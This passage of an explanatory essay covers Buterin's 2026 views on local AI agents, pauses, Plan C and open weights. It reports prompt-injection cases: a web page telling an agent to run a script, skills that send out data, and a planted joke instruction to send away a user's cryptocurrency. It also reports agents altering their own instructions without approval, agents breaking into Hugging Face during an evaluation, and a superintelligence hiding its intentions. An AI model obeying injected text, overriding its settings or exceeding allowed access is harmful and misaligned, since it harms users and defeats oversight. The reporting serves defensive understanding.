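Running a model at home can create new dangers if the software around it is insecure. Buterin's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents that had become the fastest-growing project on GitHub, the code-sharing site. He quotes security researchers who found that its agents could change critical settings, including their own basic instructions, without asking a human. The security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack by having an agent summarise web pages, one of which contained instructions to download and run a script. Buterin included a joke version of this attack in his own post, with instructions for any AI reading it to send away its user's cryptocurrency.

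Attackers can also reach an agent through skills, which are text files, often with small programs attached, that teach it how to do a task. People share them online. One skill silently sent data to a server controlled by its author. Buterin also quotes a finding that roughly 15 per cent of the skills some researchers had seen contained malicious instructions. He doesn't name the researchers in his text or explain how they chose the skills, so the figure suggests that malicious skills are common but can't be treated as the rate for all skills.

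These flaws are in the agent software, so publishing a model's weights doesn't fix them. An agent on a home computer may be more exposed, because it runs on the same machine as its owner's files and no company is watching for attacks. Buterin blames the culture around OpenClaw's developers more than the developers themselves. He calls that culture "utterly cavalier" about privacy and security, even among people who build local open-source AI.

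His own defence begins with a sandbox that lets the agent see only one folder and whatever else he has chosen to share. A separate program controls the agent's access to his email and Signal accounts. It lets the agent read messages and write to Buterin himself, but sends messages to anyone else only after he approves them in a confirmation window. An agent that can read his messages and search the web could still reveal private information in a search query. He suggests that private messages might be shown only to models with no internet access.

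Buterin turns this into a general rule that a human and a model should both approve any risky action, with a delay or extra steps if the human wants to overrule the model. He hopes they will make different mistakes. If each missed one scam in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one scam in a hundred would get past both. In practice the mistakes may well be related, because a clever attacker will write a message that looks convincing to both. Someone who sees dozens of confirmation windows a day may also stop reading them.

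He tested the rule by asking his model to send an email that looked like a scam. He got a refusal the first time but only advice to reconsider the second time, which left the decision to him. For cryptocurrency wallets, he would allow up to $100 a day without human confirmation, which would cover small payments while preventing a ruinous theft.

### The debate with Verdon

Guillaume Verdon is a physicist and former Google engineer who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He and Buterin debated in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, an episode of the a16z crypto show podcast released on 25 March 2026. Buterin had written in his February plan, in a passage quoted by Erdscribe, that developing AGI (AI that can do most things a human mind can) should be about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration".

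Buterin and Verdon both want to keep a few companies or governments from controlling AI, and they spent almost 18 minutes of the debate on open source, open hardware and local models. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* reports Verdon's argument that broad, competitive progress spreads power better than any rule could. Open models suit his view because every competitor can build on them, and they suit Buterin's because they make each user less dependent on whoever wins.

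Buterin and Verdon disagree about whether to slow AI development. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that he doesn't oppose AGI but thinks it would be safer in eight years than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile, but not a 400-year one. His best argument was that adding computers doesn't speed up the parts of progress that involve people and their circumstances. He pointed to American cities where some residents build advanced technology while others are homeless.

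A rough calculation shows why he can accept one delay and reject the other. Suppose that AGI, if it goes well, would bring the same benefit every year for the next 400 years. Waiting four years would lose 1 per cent of the total, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, but waiting 400 years would lose all of it. The numbers are illustrative, and someone with a disease that AGI might cure within four years could reasonably object to them, but they show how even a small gain in safety can justify a short delay.

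Verdon's best argument is that a delay may not make anyone safer. If only careful developers slow down, less scrupulous ones take the lead, which could be worse than no delay. Buterin's soft pause is meant to avoid this, but he conceded a good deal in the debate when he admitted he wasn't sure humanity is able to choose the eight-year path.

Verdon's claim that fast progress spreads power is less convincing. The internet spread power for a while, but then a handful of platforms took much of it. If small leads in AI widen, as Buterin had warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast, faster progress mainly helps whoever is already ahead.

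Critics on the e/acc side also say that Buterin's decentralised tools don't address hardware. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few organisations can afford. This is a fair objection to relying on open weights, since people who can copy a model still can't train the next one. It applies equally to Verdon's position, because faster competition won't spread power very far if so few can afford to compete. But the concentration would help a soft pause, because a worldwide limit on computing power is far easier to enforce when most of the chips come from a few manufacturers and sit in large data centres.

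## June to November 2026: the fight over open weights and the answer to Scott Alexander

Only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but some of them publish the weights. By 2026 the best open-weight models came from China, and American companies had accused Chinese labs of relying on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Countries without a frontier lab had to choose whose AI to depend on.

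At the end of May, Buterin urged European innovators to build in the open rather than copy Silicon Valley's closed systems, as Miller reported in *Buterin Advocates for Open Source as Europe Seeks Tech Innovation* (2026). He repeated his call for technology that people can check at every layer, and recommended "sanctuary technologies", which protect users from outside interference and help them run AI locally.

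Europe had a stronger reason to listen two weeks later, when the US government used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, said in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology, but had never felt what it was like to be "on the side that actually has to face the kill switch". The US government cannot switch off weights that a European company has already downloaded. But the company still needs somewhere to run them, and the European Commission's plan, published on 3 June, covered chips and cloud computing as well as AI and open source.

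In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a very large model, Kimi K3, and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's machines. Krywko also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

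Moonshot released the weights later that month. Despite Ball's warning, OpenAI joined Google in signing an open letter supporting open models, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026). Jensen Huang, founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, led the letter, and Anthropic declined to sign it.

### SURA and Plan C

Buterin set out his view of open-weight labs most directly in an argument with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote "AI 2027". Around the start of November, Alexander published "Against SURA", which criticized what he saw as a growing consensus among people who fear superintelligence. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition, which says that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if its rivals carry on, that worried employees should quit,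 including those who work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI without waiting for others. Alexander complains that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

Alexander's own first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He doubts that it will happen, so he wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in good shape. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, his reply of 28 November, summarises the fallback in four steps. ("Alignment-pilled" companies are those that take seriously the problem of making AI share human values.)

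1. The alignment-pilled companies race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

Buterin admits that Plan C makes perfect sense from the inside. He says he has only medium confidence in his reply to Alexander, whom he calls one of his heroes since his teens. But he thinks the plan amounts to the openly jingoistic case for American AI, in which "we are the good guys" and so should get there first.

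He finds it strange however one expects AI to develop. If AI is a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, he thinks the natural instinct is to share it with all humanity. If it could destroy the world within three years, he thinks the natural reaction is horror that people who believe this are building it at full speed.

### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

Buterin bases his objection on one of Alexander's old essays, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons". Alexander argued that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works just as well for the bad side. Buterin takes from this a rule close to Kant's, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In his view, Plan C fails this test because a lead in AI is as useful to a lab with bad aims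 as to one with good aims, and both may sincerely believe their aims are good.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he expects labs would race each other if several adopted the plan. Each might treat a rival's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. To keep a lead, labs would have an incentive to be secretive and to keep narrowing the trusted group.

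Suppose three labs each consider themselves the careful one, and the leader is two months ahead of the second. If they trust each other, all three can pause and use their combined lead over everyone else to make their AI safe. Otherwise, the leader has at most two months for that work, and the second lab has a reason to skimp on safety to catch up. So Plan C relies heavily on its second step, a pause among labs that have just spent years competing with each other.

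It also relies on some technical luck. According to EconoTimes, Buterin doubts three of its assumptions: that anyone can align such a powerful system, that a lab can separate the system's abilities from what makes it safe, and that the leader can stay in control during a high-pressure race.

Buterin blames the popularity of such plans on a cultural shift in AI circles around San Francisco, from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. A large coalition looks for rules that people with very different values could accept, while a small one tries to make sure the right people win and trusts them to be generous afterwards. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he contrasted the newer attitude with the ideals behind open-source software, decentralised cryptography and internet protocols that anyone can use without permission. He also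 pointed out that the labs' plans for sharing the wealth from AI focus on their own countries, so most people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim to it.

His rule is weak here because it is based on what would happen if everyone behaved in a certain way. If everyone followed SURA, there would be no race, but Alexander is worried about a world in which only the careful people follow it.

### Alexander's defence

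Alexander answered on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints the passage. He says he has nothing against win-win bargains, since both of his preferred outcomes are agreed pauses, the first among everyone and the second among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that the second might fail, but he rejects the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He would like no country to have nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one to give them up while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks American party politics is vicious, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils.

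Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes an economic case for the same conclusion. Safety measures such as closer monitoring, or a delay when something looks risky, cost money and time, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

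Pace thinks Alexander chose the wrong comparisons. Pace imagines a government that discovers drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. It also discovers a second group that is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest them too.

The two men disagree about whether the better side is doing the dangerous thing. Building a superintelligence may risk killing everyone, whoever builds it, whereas voting for a Democrat doesn't. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful lab with a few months' lead would probably make its AI safe. If it would probably fail, Pace's comparisons and SURA fit better. Nobody has good evidence on this, which is one reason Mowshowitz respects people on both sides of the question, even though he thinks "Against SURA" is mostly wrong.

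There are also options between quitting and racing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one lab stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. This offers an answer to Alexander's question about what happens if the race continues. It also does well on Buterin's test, because the race would end if every lab did it, and a lab that tried it alone would lose some time but would not permanently lose its place in the field. Buterin presents SURA as only one choice for worried employees. EconoTimes reports that he also suggested work devoted entirely to social benefit, or leaving with dignity.

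### Open-weight labs and the charge of distillation

Plan C works only while the other companies stay behind, and open-weight labs make that harder by publishing models those companies can build on. In the outline of his essay, Buterin says he has sympathy for these labs "in China and elsewhere" and has a hard time taking seriously the people who call them "distillation attackers". According to EconoTimes, he argued that a single label shouldn't cover all of them, and that public weights reduce the advantage of closed labs and give more people access to defensive tools. The point about defensive tools extends his reply to "AI 2027".

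The complaint behind the label "attack" has some merit. A closed lab spends a great deal on training, and a rival can get much of the benefit cheaply by copying the results through the lab's own service, usually against its terms. The copy may pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards. But "attack" suggests a break-in, and distillation can be done by asking questions and collecting the answers, as any paying customer can. The closed labs also trained their models on an enormous amount of other people's writing, much of it without asking.

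The accusation also weakens one of the main arguments against SURA. Its opponents say that if the careful American labs stopped, Chinese labs would overtake them. Chinese labs would still make some progress through their own research. But the more they rely on distilling the outputs of American models, the more they would slow down, and the less likely they would be to overtake American labs that paused.

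### A transparent sandbox

Buterin ends his outline by asking how he would approach AI safety if he worried more about both superintelligence and open weights but kept the moral principles he had learned from Alexander. EconoTimes describes a proposal that would suit someone with those views. Buterin calls it a "transparent sandbox", and it would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the complete set.

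One way to do this would be to give each country some of the model's layers, the stages of calculation that every request passes through. No country could then run the model alone, and any of them could stop it by switching off its own part. This resembles the veto in Buterin's soft pause, but it would apply to one model and operate all the time.

Splitting the model across sites would make it slower. If three sites on different continents each held a third of the layers, and data took a tenth of a second to travel from one site to the next, each user would get about three tokens a second, well below Buterin's minimum of 50. The sites could still serve many users at once, so total output might be large. Slowness may also be acceptable for a system that people want to watch closely.

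Security would be harder to guarantee. The countries would have to split the training too, or someone would have the complete weights at the start and could keep a copy. The holders could also secretly pool their parts. If outsiders can use the model, they can distil it into an imperfect copy without access to the weights.

The sandbox answers Plan C more directly than open weights do. It would spread control over a powerful model among countries that don't trust each other, without giving the model to everyone who might misuse it. But those countries would have to cooperate before the model existed, and Alexander doubts they will manage even a pause.

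### How Alexander and Anthropic see open weights

Alexander is much closer to Buterin on open weights than on Plan C. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written a month after the industry's letter, he calls himself neutral. He thinks open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI, and that they could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He doubts that open release can last, because anyone can retrain a published model to hack all day, but he doesn't want to spend political effort on banning it now.

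His reason is that governments hate preparing for disasters and love reacting to them. He would save pre-emptive action for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligence that hides its intentions until it is ready to strike. He thinks criminals who use open models will give plenty of warning, and he expects the government to panic and ban open weights after hacking causes a few billion dollars of damage. He applies the same argument to bioterrorism, where the typical attack kills nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, he argues, and two deaths from AI-assisted anthrax would be enough to bring on a ban.

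A late ban would do some good, because it would stop labs from publishing anything stronger and most people who download a model can't improve it much, but it would not remove the models people already had. Alexander also admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. If terrorists tried something once every two years on average, and AI took six months to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of even one attempt in that time would be only about 22 per cent. Alexander thinks AI would make attempts more frequent, and that hacking would alarm people first. That is plausible, but relying on a warning would still depend heavily on luck.

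Anthropic's position would avoid this gamble. In its response to the July letter, the company supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". This only works if somebody tests every sufficiently capable model before its developer publishes it. The tests have to be compulsory, because the developers most likely to skip them are the most worrying ones. Buterin was sympathetic to a similar requirement in SB 1047.

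But Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if a test kept its free competitors off the market. Whoever sets the standard also decides how much danger is too much. American law wouldn't bind a Chinese lab publishing in China. Alexander calls the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If it is right, Anthropic's condition would soon exclude the best of them.

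### Six months behind

Alexander estimates that the best open-weight model is about six months behind the best closed models, and says this has been true for several years. The figure is rough, and the gap probably varies by ability.

Such a short gap supports Buterin's argument about power. A company can't easily impose harsh terms on customers who can get something almost as good for free. A European firm that lost Anthropic's best models in June could have switched to an open model about as good as the ones it had been using at Christmas. The hedge Buterin described in May 2024 is also more useful if it is six months out of date rather than three years.

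The same gap undermines his argument from that year that open models are less likely to cause a catastrophe, because that argument depended on the models being small. Kimi K3 is far too big for a laptop, and criminals can rent servers. With a six-month gap, open models will be able to do everything today's closed models can in half a year, without a company's controls.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident supports Buterin's doubts about trusting a single lab, since the agents belonged to a company that keeps its best weights private. It also shows what open models may be able to do by early 2027. Alexander doesn't cite a case in which criminals used an open-weight model to do comparable damage. There is equally little evidence that open models help defenders, and Buterin's own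 test with a scam email gave mixed results.

Alexander finds the six-month gap reassuring when he considers an AI takeover, because loyal closed AIs would have half a year to prepare for a dangerous open one. But if the closed AIs are not loyal, the open models would be the defenders, and Kokotajlo expects defenders who are six months behind to lose. Open weights therefore do more to limit the power of companies than to stop a hostile superintelligence.

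Six months is also a short time to repair the world's computers. In early December the US government, Amazon, Apple, Google and other companies urged a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from this in *AI #197* that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody had planned for, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Big organisations often take years to replace their encryption, so many would still be using the old kind if an open model became able to break it six months after the first AI did.
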